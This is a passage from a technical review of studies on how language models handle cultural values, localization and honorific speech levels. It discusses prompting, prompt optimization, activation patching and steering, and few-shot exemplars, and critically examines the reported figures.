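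|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | China | 1,350 | 948 | −29.8% | 5 of 6 |
| English | United States | 655 | 682 | +4.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Chinese | China | 1,145 | 1,059 | −7.5% | 2 of 6 |
| Chinese | United States | 868 | 855 | −1.5% | 3 of 6 |

With English prompts, the whole gain came from naming China. Telling a model in English to be American mostly made it overshoot Americans' actual scores. For example, GPT-5's indulgence score rose from 78.5 to 108, while Americans score 68.

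Part of the difference between the languages comes from where the models started. Models questioned in Chinese started 15 per cent closer to China, so naming China had less room to move them. But English prompts that named China also brought the models closer to it than the Chinese prompts did, and models answering in Chinese hardly moved towards the United States, although they had plenty of room to.

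Luther and Brown conclude that models are more flexible in English, which may be because the models learned to follow instructions mainly from English examples. "An average person" in a Chinese prompt may also already suggest a Chinese person, though this doesn't explain why naming the United States had so little effect. The translation may matter too. Some of the Chinese questions use the familiar *nǐ* and others the respectful *nín*, and the researchers didn't test whether such details affected the answers.

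One language pair and six models are too few to settle which explanation is right. The improvement towards China in Chinese came entirely from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, while the other four models moved slightly away. Research on more languages suggests that the pattern will vary. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on political topics in 16 languages and found that two languages could produce clearly different answers on public transport and similar or opposite ones on another topic.

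Newer models also respond to cultural prompts in other languages. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, each matched to countries where people speak it. They compared three ways of mentioning the country, all in the local language. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to human answers, compared with asking the same question in English without mentioning a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further from the human answers.

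| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching the language alone barely helped. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and closed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original gap. A complete match was impossible because the model gave one answer to each question, while people within a country disagree.

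The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where the prompts were in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. So a cultural prompt can work well outside English, at least where a country's values differ clearly from the model's defaults. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't also test English prompts naming Jordan or China, so their results can't show whether English or the local language works better.

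Developers are more likely to tell a model where its users come from than to ask it to forecast a survey. Of the three prompts compared, "I am from…" is the closest to what they would write, and it had the weakest effect. This may be appropriate, since a user who mentions a country has not asked the model to adopt that country's opinions.

### Letting a program write the prompt

All these prompts are short sentences that a researcher wrote by hand, so their limits might reflect poor wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with DSPy, a software library that searches for better prompts automatically. One model proposes several instructions. The program then tries each on the model under test, measures the resulting distance on the cultural map, keeps the best instruction and repeats the process.

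The researchers used two search methods. COPRO rewrites only the instruction, while MIPROv2 searches more widely and can also add worked examples, so its results may not show the effect of instructions alone. To check that the prompts worked for new countries, the researchers optimized them on four-fifths of the countries and measured the distance on the rest, repeating this five times so that each country was left out once. The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country.

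| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | MIPROv2, small proposer | MIPROv2, large proposer | COPRO, large proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.36 | 1.86 |

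The hand-written sentence reduced the average distance for every model, by between 29 and 56 per cent. Optimizing the prompt with MIPROv2, with a large model (GPT-OSS 120B) proposing the candidates, reduced it further for four of the five models, and for Llama 4 it cut the remaining distance by more than half. For Llama 3.3, no optimized prompt did as well as the hand-written sentence.

Eren and colleagues write that optimization beat manual prompting in most settings, but their table supports this only for the best configuration. Across both optimization methods, each run with a small and a large model proposing the prompts, the optimized prompt beat the manual one in 8 of 20 cases, four of them with Llama 4. A developer who lets a weak model write the prompts may therefore get worse results than from a simple one-sentence manual prompt.

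The gains by country resemble those Tao and colleagues found. With the best configuration, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Both figures may be somewhat inflated because they include runs in which the optimizer had trained on the country in question.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported less encouraging results from an earlier test with the same library. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 opinion questions for 15 countries. With a hand-written prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt with worked examples lowered the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, a neighbouring country's answers would still predict a nation's opinions better than the model's would.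 Some of the gap may be an artefact, because national averages fall between the options on the scale, whereas a model has to pick one.

### From survey answers to speech

A model can answer these surveys without writing a sentence. In both of their questionnaires, including the Chinese one, Luther and Brown instruct the model to reply with a number and no reasons. One of Tao and colleagues' ten questions asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. A model can answer this correctly for South Korea without choosing between the haeyo and hapsyo speech levels or keeping the same verb ending through five sentences.

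The surveys therefore mainly test what a model has learned about a population. The success of the prompt "How do you think someone from… would answer?" is consistent with this, since answering it takes a prediction rather than a change in behaviour. The survey results are public, so the models' training data may also include them.

Two models that did fairly well on the value surveys did badly in tests of speech level. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the named countries with a hand-written prompt, but in *LoCar* it seldom kept to haeyo throughout an answer. GPT-4o cut its average distance from the named countries by about a third, but in the Javanese conversations it did no better than a program that always wrote ngoko. A model can therefore do fairly well on a value survey and still use the wrong speech level, though the tests used different countries, languages and prompts, so they don't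 show that the two abilities are unrelated.

Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but caution against assuming the same of language models. Eren and colleagues add that a shorter distance on the map need not mean appropriate behaviour in a longer conversation. Work on free text gives reason for these doubts. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) describes earlier findings that models can distinguish opposing values but don't apply them consistently when giving advice.

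Models' preferences can be unstable even in a decision that involves no conversation. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants whose cover letters differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed their preferences substantially on some dimensions, particularly between long-term and short-term outlooks. The prompts named no country, so the experiment did not test cultural prompting, but it shows that answers to one form of question may reveal little about answers to another.

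Some newer studies are closer to ordinary use. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dilemmas instead of direct questions, because models often give neutral or safety-driven answers to direct questions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), models write advice in response to personal problems that end with "What should I do?", and other models score the advice for individualism.

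International surveys also leave out what is specific to one society. *LKValues* (2026), a questionnaire on Sri Lankan values, added 15 scenarios on values that the international questions had missed. Similarly, none of the ten questions behind the cultural map concerns ritual refusal in Iran, so a model could match Iran's position on that map exactly and still take a taxi driver's refusal of payment literally.

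## Studies of why instructions fail inside the model

A model that takes the taxi driver's offer literally may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it but not use it. Researchers often can't tell which from the model's answers alone. If its weights are public, they can investigate further by reading and changing the numbers it computes between prompt and answer.

There are five main explanations for why instructions about politeness fail. For honorifics, most of them are still assertions.

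| Proposed cause | Nearest test so far | Tested on honorifics? |
|---|---|---|
| Little training text in the polite registers | Comparison of languages with equal amounts of training text | No |
| A strong default register, from web text and assistant training | Pushing a model towards slang from the inside | Only as general formality, in Japanese and Hindi |
| Instruction training mostly in English | Comparison of prompts in different languages | No |
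| Word pieces that split honorific endings | Scoring of tokenizers in 22 languages | No |
| No stable record of who is speaking to whom | Reading the activations of one small Japanese model | Yes, but only by observation |

### Training text, word pieces and English instructions

The obvious explanation for Javanese is that models are trained on too little polite text. Aji and Cohn suggested this when they found that models understood krama, the polite register, less well than ngoko, the casual one. A proper test would need two models that differ only in how much krama they were trained on, and no such pair seems to exist.

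The best evidence that the amount of training text matters comes from comparing whole languages. Models predict text less well in agglutinative languages such as Turkish than in languages such as English. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Many tokenizers choose these pieces by frequency, so a cut can fall in the middle of an ending. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) tested this idea by scoring how well tokenizers' cuts match the boundaries between stems and endings. The match did not explain the gap, although other aspects of tokenization quality seemed to play some part. The gap shrank most when models were trained on equal amounts of text, with the amounts adjusted for scripts that need more bytes to write the same content.

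The tokenizer could still cause problems with honorifics. Confusing two verb endings barely affects how well a model predicts text on average, so a test of that average could miss the problem. Korean spelling adds another difficulty. In honorific forms of "met" such as *mannasyeosseoyo*, listed in *Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021), the respect suffix and past tense are fused in one written syllable, so splitting the word between syllables cannot separate them. For Turkish, *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports that very small vocabularies of word pieces break words up too much and very large ones hide the endings, and that both lowered scores on tests that depend on word structure.

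Still, tokenization is unlikely to be the main cause. In the Korean car test, several models wrote hae almost perfectly but failed at haeyo, even though each model used the same tokenizer for both. Javanese speakers mark rank mostly with whole words, so split endings can't explain much of the models' trouble with Javanese.

There is less evidence on English instruction training. Luther and Brown suggested it as a reason cultural prompts worked better in English than in Chinese. *Imperative Interference* (2026) cites a study of system prompts in five languages that found large differences between languages in how well the prompts steered a model. English instruction training could explain such differences, but they would also arise if models understood some languages less well than others.

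### The explicit–implicit localization gap

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. The model had the fact but did not use it when the language of the question was the only cue to Japan.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. The paper, published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, revises many of the figures in their April 2025 preprint, which had the same title, authors and seven models. Its claims are also more cautious. For example, they concluded in the preprint that localization does not depend on the task, but in the published paper they suggest only that it may generalize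 across tasks.

The benchmark has 11,974 entries in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most pair a local answer with an American one. The model has to pick the user's likely name or city, or answer questions about food, traditions, laws and customs. The gap for Turkish, for instance, is:

gap = accuracy(English question with "I live in Turkey") − accuracy(Turkish question with no country)

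The researchers also tried prompts that stated only the user's language, such as "I am currently speaking Turkish". The table gives the percentage of local answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Language of the question only | User's language stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 69.7 | 83.4 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4 | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
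| Llama 3.1 8B, before assistant training | 54.3 | 60.5 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 88.5 | 89.2 |

Within each family, the smaller model had the larger gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 31 points before assistant training and 34 points after it, so that training can't be the main source of the gap, at least in this model.

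For the larger models, stating the language worked about as well as stating the country. Even a single word such as "baklava" or "rickshaw" at the start of the prompt narrowed the gap sharply in most cases. For Gemma 2 9B in Russian, the gap fell from 39 points to 10. But the added word was sometimes a city, such as Istanbul, which could also be one of the answers to the questions about where the user lives.

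The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The comparison changes the language as well as the country, so weak Turkish or Bengali would also widen it. Aya's gap in Bengali was 68 points, and Bengali is not among the 23 languages that Aya Expanse supports. (Aya's gaps in the breakdown by language are all at least 13 points, which doesn't fit the difference of under 7 in the table.)

Some of the questions also can't be answered well without more information. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities and 32 per cent of those about names. Its gap was largest for English, at 34 points, perhaps because a user who writes in English could live almost anywhere.

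### Finding the layers with activation patching

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find out which layers carry a particular piece of information. Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers:

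1. They ran the model on a question in Russian that included the user's country, with answers labelled A and B, and saved the activations of the last token after one layer.
2. They ran it on the same question without the country, with answers labelled 1 and 2. On its own, this prompt produced the non-local answer.
3. During this run, they replaced the last token's activations at the same layer with the saved ones, and recorded the answer.
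4. They repeated the procedure for each layer.

The different labels show what the saved activations contributed. If the model answers "B", the patch copied a finished answer from the other run. If it answers "2", the model switched to the local answer but used the labels in its own prompt.

Patches in the early layers had little effect, because later layers rebuilt the information from the prompt. Patches in the last layers produced letters. Patches in between, from about layer 23 to layer 30, often made the model give the local answer with the correct number. The researchers then patched activations from a translated question that named no country into a run on the English version. The effect appeared in the same layers but was weaker. They infer that the language of a prompt may not give the model enough context to adapt to the culture.

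Patching alone can't prove that these layers represent a culture. Both runs contained the same question with the same two answers, so the saved activations might have carried "Sergey" or "the second option" instead of "Russia". A better test is whether the same activations help with a different question.

### What activation steering achieved

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model writes. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated it from two sets of prompts:

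v = average activations (country named, local answer) − average activations (no country, non-local answer)

new activations = old activations + α × v

The strength, α, multiplies v. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1), and an α of 2 would add (4, −2). In Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers instead of two.

The table gives the percentage of local answers from Gemma 2 9B. The "borrowed" vector for each country is an average of the other countries' vectors.

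| Country | No country named | Borrowed vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8 | 69.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| France | 54.7 | 58.6 | 64.8 | 88.4 |
| Russia | 53.2 | 69.0 | 75.5 | 87.7 |
| Turkey | 55.9 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 91.9 |
| United States | 52.4 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 88.3 |

On average, steering with a country's own vector closed about half the gap. Naming the country in the prompt worked better everywhere. The researchers picked the best-performing layer and strength for each country, which may slightly overstate how well steering works.

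A vector calculated only from questions about names raised accuracy on questions about cities from 46.6 to 89.6 per cent. The two sets of questions had different answers, so the vector must have encoded something more general about the place. But on CulturalBench, the part of the benchmark closest to social norms, the same vector raised accuracy only from 74.2 to 79.8 per cent, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure.

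With two answers to choose from, a vector might also work by representing only "not American", so the researchers also tested five answers, each from a different country. Steering raised average accuracy from 29 to 54 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when the prompt named the country. Representing only "not American" can't explain all of that gain, but accuracy for France rose only from 23 to 31 per cent.

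### Stereotypes as a cost of naming the culture

Naming a country helps a model choose the right answer, but it also affects open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 writing tasks, such as a bedtime story or a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars, and collected 30 texts per task. They converted each text into a vector representing its meaning and measured the similarity between vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

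Stating the user's country made the texts more alike. For Gemma 2 9B, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368, and the other Gemma and Llama models changed by similar amounts. GPT-4o's rise, from 0.317 to 0.324, is small enough to be due to chance. Similarity probably increased because the country was the only information the model had about the user, so it repeatedly included the country in its stories.

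GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts by Gemma 2 9B and chose the more stereotypical one, which relied more on clichés about the culture. In separate comparisons, it chose the one more faithful to the culture. It could declare a tie. The scores below appear to be the percentage of comparisons that each kind of text won.

| Language | Stereotypical: no country | Stereotypical: country named | Stereotypical: steered | Faithful: no country | Faithful: country named | Faithful: steered |
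|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.1 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 18.3 | 45.6 |
| Russian | 0.8 | 15.8 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| French | 0.6 | 19.2 | 26.7 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| English | 0.8 | 40.3 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 |
| Turkish | 0.3 | 22.2 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

Naming the country raised both scores in every language. A story that never mentions Turkey can contain neither clichés nor true statements about it, so some of the added stereotyping is unavoidable if a story is to have any local content.

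The researchers conclude that steering gives less stereotypical and more faithful text than naming the country, with one exception for each measure. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, which reach ten points. The clear differences are the drop in stereotyping in English and the rise in faithfulness in Bengali. No one from these cultures rated the texts.

Developers who want polite Korean may be able to avoid this problem by naming the hapsyo speech level in the instruction. That should not lead the model to mention kimchi, whereas "answer as a Korean would" might. This is only a reasonable guess, because Veselovsky and colleagues did not test instructions about speech levels.

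### Where steering helps little or does harm

Steering can also produce content from the wrong country. With an English prompt and the vector for Turkey, Gemma 2 9B named a Syrian dip when asked for a local dish, and described a traditional dance from the Levant. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector may represent a broad region instead of a country.

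Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points from 65 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by about 2 to 4 points from 69 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

A team from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) entered a steered model in a 2026 competition on everyday cultural knowledge. Their system, described in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), added a vector for the target language to Qwen2.5-72B. It came seventh of 17 on the multiple-choice questions, with 87.0 per cent correct against the winner's 96.8. In later tests, steering improved results for individual regions by at most 1.5 points and made some worse. The best layer to steer changed with both the task and the wording of the prompt. The language vectors did affect the model's answers,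 since random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect on average, but they did not reliably improve them.

These small gains don't contradict the larger ones in Gemma. The competition's questions already named the country (for example, which sport men in Ireland most like to watch), so steering had little to add. Al Ghussin and colleagues also derived their vectors from translated sentences in each language rather than from cultural questions, so several Spanish-speaking countries had to share one vector.

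In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) trained a vector on pairs of better and worse answers instead of averaging activations, and left the model's weights unchanged. They also wrote a harder benchmark that compares countries with a shared language, such as Egypt and Morocco, and includes each question with and without the country named. They report that YaPO consistently closes the localization gap, but their results for Gemma 2 2B support a much weaker claim.

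| Multiple-choice questions | Country named (% right) | Country left out (% right) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, no steering | 26.2 | 21.9 | 4.3 |
| Portuguese, YaPO | 44.0 | 38.2 | 5.8 |
| Arabic, no steering | 21.7 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Arabic, YaPO | 24.7 | 22.5 | 2.2 |

(The paper prints 21.0 for unsteered Arabic with the country left out, but its four regional scores average 18.9.)

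In Portuguese, YaPO raised accuracy a great deal, but it also widened the gap, in percentage points, between prompts that name the country and those that don't. The researchers prefer to divide the gap by average accuracy, so that a weak model doesn't look good merely because both its scores are low. On that measure, the gap shrank by 10 per cent in Portuguese and 24 per cent in Arabic. YaPO therefore improved accuracy on both kinds of prompt but left most of the gap between them.

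Bounhar and colleagues also tested the simple averaging method that Veselovsky and colleagues had used. It did well on multiple-choice questions in Portuguese but lowered the average score of longer answers from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10, even when the prompt named the country. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, GPT-4o had judged steered texts more fluent than those written with the country in the prompt. The tests used different model sizes, steering strengths and scoring, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

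### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

These studies support distinguishing knowledge that a model lacks from knowledge that it has but a prompt fails to draw out. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56 to 90 per cent when the user mentioned a country. Three or four words could not have supplied the knowledge behind that rise, so the model must already have contained much of what it needed.

Other work on model internals suggests how a model could process Turkish without using the information it has learned about Turkey. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, or single numbers within a layer, that contribute to correct answers about cultures, and excluded those that only respond to country names. Switching off these neurons, which made up fewer than 1 per cent of the model's total, lowered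 its scores on cultural tests by up to 30 per cent but hardly affected its scores on general language tests. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such neurons are largely separate from those that handle a particular language. Yamamoto and colleagues found the culture neurons mostly in the early and middle layers, while the other study found them mostly in the upper layers, perhaps because the two studies selected neurons by different methods.

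Idioms show both kinds of failure clearly. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) first asked models what an idiom means without any context, then used the same words in a sentence or conversation, sometimes literally. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 25%. The low-resource group includes Javanese and Persian.

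| Model | Meaning without context, high-resource | Meaning without context, low-resource | Literal use in context, high-resource | Literal use in context, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 92.5 | 40.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 84.0 | 35.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 53.3 |

Gemma did not know roughly a third of the idioms in low-resource languages, and hints about context could not make up for that. In the high-resource languages (Chinese, Japanese and Russian), all three models knew nearly every idiom but usually failed to recognise when the words were meant literally. Similarly, a model that keeps its usual register after an instruction to change it may know the other register but fail to switch to it.

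The most effective cue seems to depend on the kind of knowledge the model needs. In the taarof tests, Persian prompts helped the larger models far more than adding the words "in Iran" did. For names, cities and food, naming the country helped more than prompting in the local language. One possible reason is that English text labels food and cities as "Turkish", whereas ritual refusals mostly occur in Persian conversations that never mention Iran. If so, a developer can't rely on either cue alone.

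For Javanese speech levels, the problem is more likely missing knowledge, since models often failed to write in a level even when the prompt named it.

### Evidence for honorific grammar

None of the localization experiments tested honorifics. The Bengali questions in Veselovsky and colleagues' benchmark concern matters such as the user's likely name, not the forms of address that *BanglaSocialBench* tests. A vector that makes "Dhaka" more likely than "Chicago" might not improve the model's choice of pronoun.

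In the closest steering experiment, *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected sentences that use the same word literally and as slang, such as "fire" for flames and for something excellent. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. In Gemma 2 9B, ten features in one layer were strongly associated with slang in English, Hebrew and Russian alike. Adding their average to the activations made the model's writing less formal in all nine languages tested, including Japanese and Hindi, which were not used to select the features.

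Pushing the model towards informality had more effect than pushing it towards formality, as one would expect if its default was already fairly formal. Kialy and colleagues attribute such a default to assistant training that favours edited, standard text, but they did not test this.

It is also unclear whether the grammar changed. GPT-4o-mini scored formality, and people checked its scores only in English, Hebrew, Russian and German. Nobody measured whether the Japanese sentences switched from polite to plain verb endings. A single scale from casual to formal would also be too simple for Korean, which has two polite levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, and separate honorifics for the person under discussion. If models rely on such a scale, it could explain why they confuse *haeyo* with *hapsyo* more often than they confuse either with the casual *hae*. Jeong and colleagues instead attribute LLM judges'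 confusion of the two polite levels to their similar surface forms, although the endings *-yo* and *-mnida* look quite different.

For Korean, the evidence is only descriptive. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features for verb endings that mark tense or politeness around layer 9 of a model and for honorifics in layer 10. Their presence suggests that the model distinguishes these forms, but not that it uses the features to choose an ending.

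One study in Japanese partly tests the idea that models keep no stable record of the relationship. Braun used classifiers, called probes, to read the activations of TinySwallow-1.5B at the last token of the prompt. The probes detected the difference in honorific register best at layer 15 of 28. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, but the probes were right only 38 per cent of the time for in-group and out-group reference and 48 per cent for unstated subjects. Yet the model usually changed its preferred continuation when the scenario changed. Braun concludes that the model computes these relationships while generating text instead of storing them at the end of the prompt.

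That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model can use information from every earlier token as it writes, so the information might have been stored at the word "manager" rather than at the last token. The probes also had few scenarios to learn from. Even the good result for honorific register calls for caution, because a probe did almost as well on indirect refusals despite the flaws in that part of the test.

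A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Patching or steering could test whether the model does. Braun describes how to do both for honorifics but has not yet run either experiment.

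## Comparisons of a plain prompt with detailed instructions and worked examples

Any developer can rewrite a prompt, whereas few can change a model's activations. Many of the failures described so far occurred with prompts that named a country or a pair of roles and gave little other guidance. Developers who get poor results from such prompts can add etiquette rules, worked examples or both.

### Culturally detailed prompts for office documents

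*Culturally-Aware Prompting in Conversational AI*, a 2026 preprint about multilingual teams in Australia, reports a large gain from better instructions. GPT-4o wrote emails, reports, meeting minutes and public briefings for three language pairs: Mandarin and English, Cantonese and English, and Mandarin and Cantonese. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of document type and language pair three times with a plain prompt and three times with a culturally aware one, producing 72 texts. Three reviewers scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it.

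| Average score | Plain prompt | Culturally aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.12 | 4.65 |
| Politeness | 3.25 | 4.72 |
| Low risk of misunderstanding | 3.05 | 4.60 |
| Readability and professionalism | 3.88 | 4.55 |
| Task completion | 4.10 | 4.48 |

These scores are evidence that prompting does not always fail. The model could already do the tasks, and the longer prompt mainly changed the manner of its responses, as one would expect if the model had the knowledge but needed instructions on when to use it.

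Mandarin and Cantonese are easier than Korean or Javanese, though, because a courteous email in either language needs few honorific forms. An average politeness score also wouldn't reveal a single wrong pronoun. A politeness classifier's score rose from 0.35 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, consistent with the reviewers' judgments, but Sadr and colleagues found that such a classifier rates many replies that break Iranian custom as polite.

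The size of the gain is also uncertain because the 72 texts come from only 12 situations. The researchers conclude that the prompt also helped with linguistically distant pairs, but its benefit did not differ significantly between language pairs. The values printed for one set of their significance tests are also inconsistent with a sample of either 72 texts or 216 individual ratings.

### Emails to a Japanese supervisor

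Japanese is a harder test because it has a full system of honorifics, called *keigo*. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. The employee asks for more time, declines an event outside working hours, disagrees with a deadline, apologises for wrong data and gives thanks. The researchers used three prompts:

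- The plain prompt asks only for a translation into Japanese.
- The audience prompt adds that a US subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asks for a polite tone that suits this relationship.
- The etiquette prompt adds a paragraph of rules. It tells the model to address superiors by surname and job title, open with a set phrase, use keigo throughout, avoid direct refusals and apologise more often.

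A trained native speaker counted features of the 15 translations. Another 50 native speakers rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate each email was and how willing they would be to comply with it.

| | English original | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intensifiers, as in "terribly sorry" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
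| Appropriateness | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

With the plain prompt, the model kept the American first names and added *-san* or *-sama*. Naming the audience was enough to make it use surnames instead, but it used job titles only when instructed to. The rule about indirectness had little visible effect, though the coder found only four to six relevant passages in each set of emails, too few to settle the matter. The pattern suggests that rules work better when they specify a form, such as a job title, than when they describe a manner, such as indirectness.

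The readers noticed much less difference than the coder did. The etiquette prompt raised appropriateness by 0.31 points, about 5 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 38 per cent in the Australian study. One likely reason is that the Japanese translations from the plain prompt were already polite and used honorific verb forms, so the longer prompts had less to correct.

The journal version, *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), describes a "threshold effect" because the etiquette rules brought no significant improvement over naming the audience. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the 2025 results, the rules added 0.11 points with a margin of error of about 0.14, so they may have added nothing or more than doubled the gain from naming the audience.

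Tenzer and colleagues expect naming the audience to be enough only in languages well represented in the training data, and expect low-resource languages to need longer instructions or a better-trained model. They didn't test this. A guide to the speech levels made almost no difference in the Javanese conversations, but unlike the Japanese prompt, the guide didn't quote any of the words the model should use.

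### How few-shot prompting works

Quoting a phrase is already a small step from telling towards showing. A few-shot prompt goes further by placing complete pairs of inputs and outputs before the new input, and the model continues the text:

answer ~ P( · | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x_new)

Each x is an input, such as an English sentence, each y is the desired output, such as its translation into formal Hindi, and k is the number of worked examples. After several formal translations, the most likely continuation is another formal translation.

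A developer with thousands of exemplars has to choose a few for each request. The usual method compares vectors that represent the texts' meanings and selects the exemplars with the highest cosine similarity to the request:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the request's vector is (3, 4) and two candidates' vectors are (4, 3) and (5, 0), the similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 15/25 = 0.60, so the program picks the first candidate. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

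Requests with similar meanings can involve different relationships between the speakers. A request for more time looks much the same whether the writer is addressing a manager or a classmate, but the Korean verb endings should differ. A collection of examples for honorifics therefore needs labels for register or roles as well as topics.

### Exemplars for politeness and register

In *RAMP*, Sarti, Htut and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem by using only exemplars in the requested register. They had two older models translate English into Spanish, French, Portuguese and Hindi, with 16 exemplars in each prompt. In one version, they followed each exemplar with a sentence naming the words that made it formal or informal, such as the French *vous*. The table gives the percentage of translations in the requested register.

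| Model | Random exemplars | With the key words named | Key words named and similar exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 7.5B | 83.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| BLOOM 175B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

Adding a sentence that named the key words helped more than choosing similar exemplars. An exemplar shows many things at once, including topic, length and tone, and the added sentence specifies which of them matters. The main experiment didn't test an instruction without exemplars, so it can't show how much the exemplars contributed. *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023) also lacked a comparison with a plain instruction. With five exemplars, its models controlled formality in German well and beat a competing system on informal translations.

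The most direct comparison for a politeness norm is on Iranian taarof, where adding twelve examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by about 20 points. Sadr and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the examples activated knowledge the model already had. But the prompt without examples never mentioned taarof, so some of the gain may have come from revealing what the test was about. A third prompt that stated the rule without examples would have separated the two effects.

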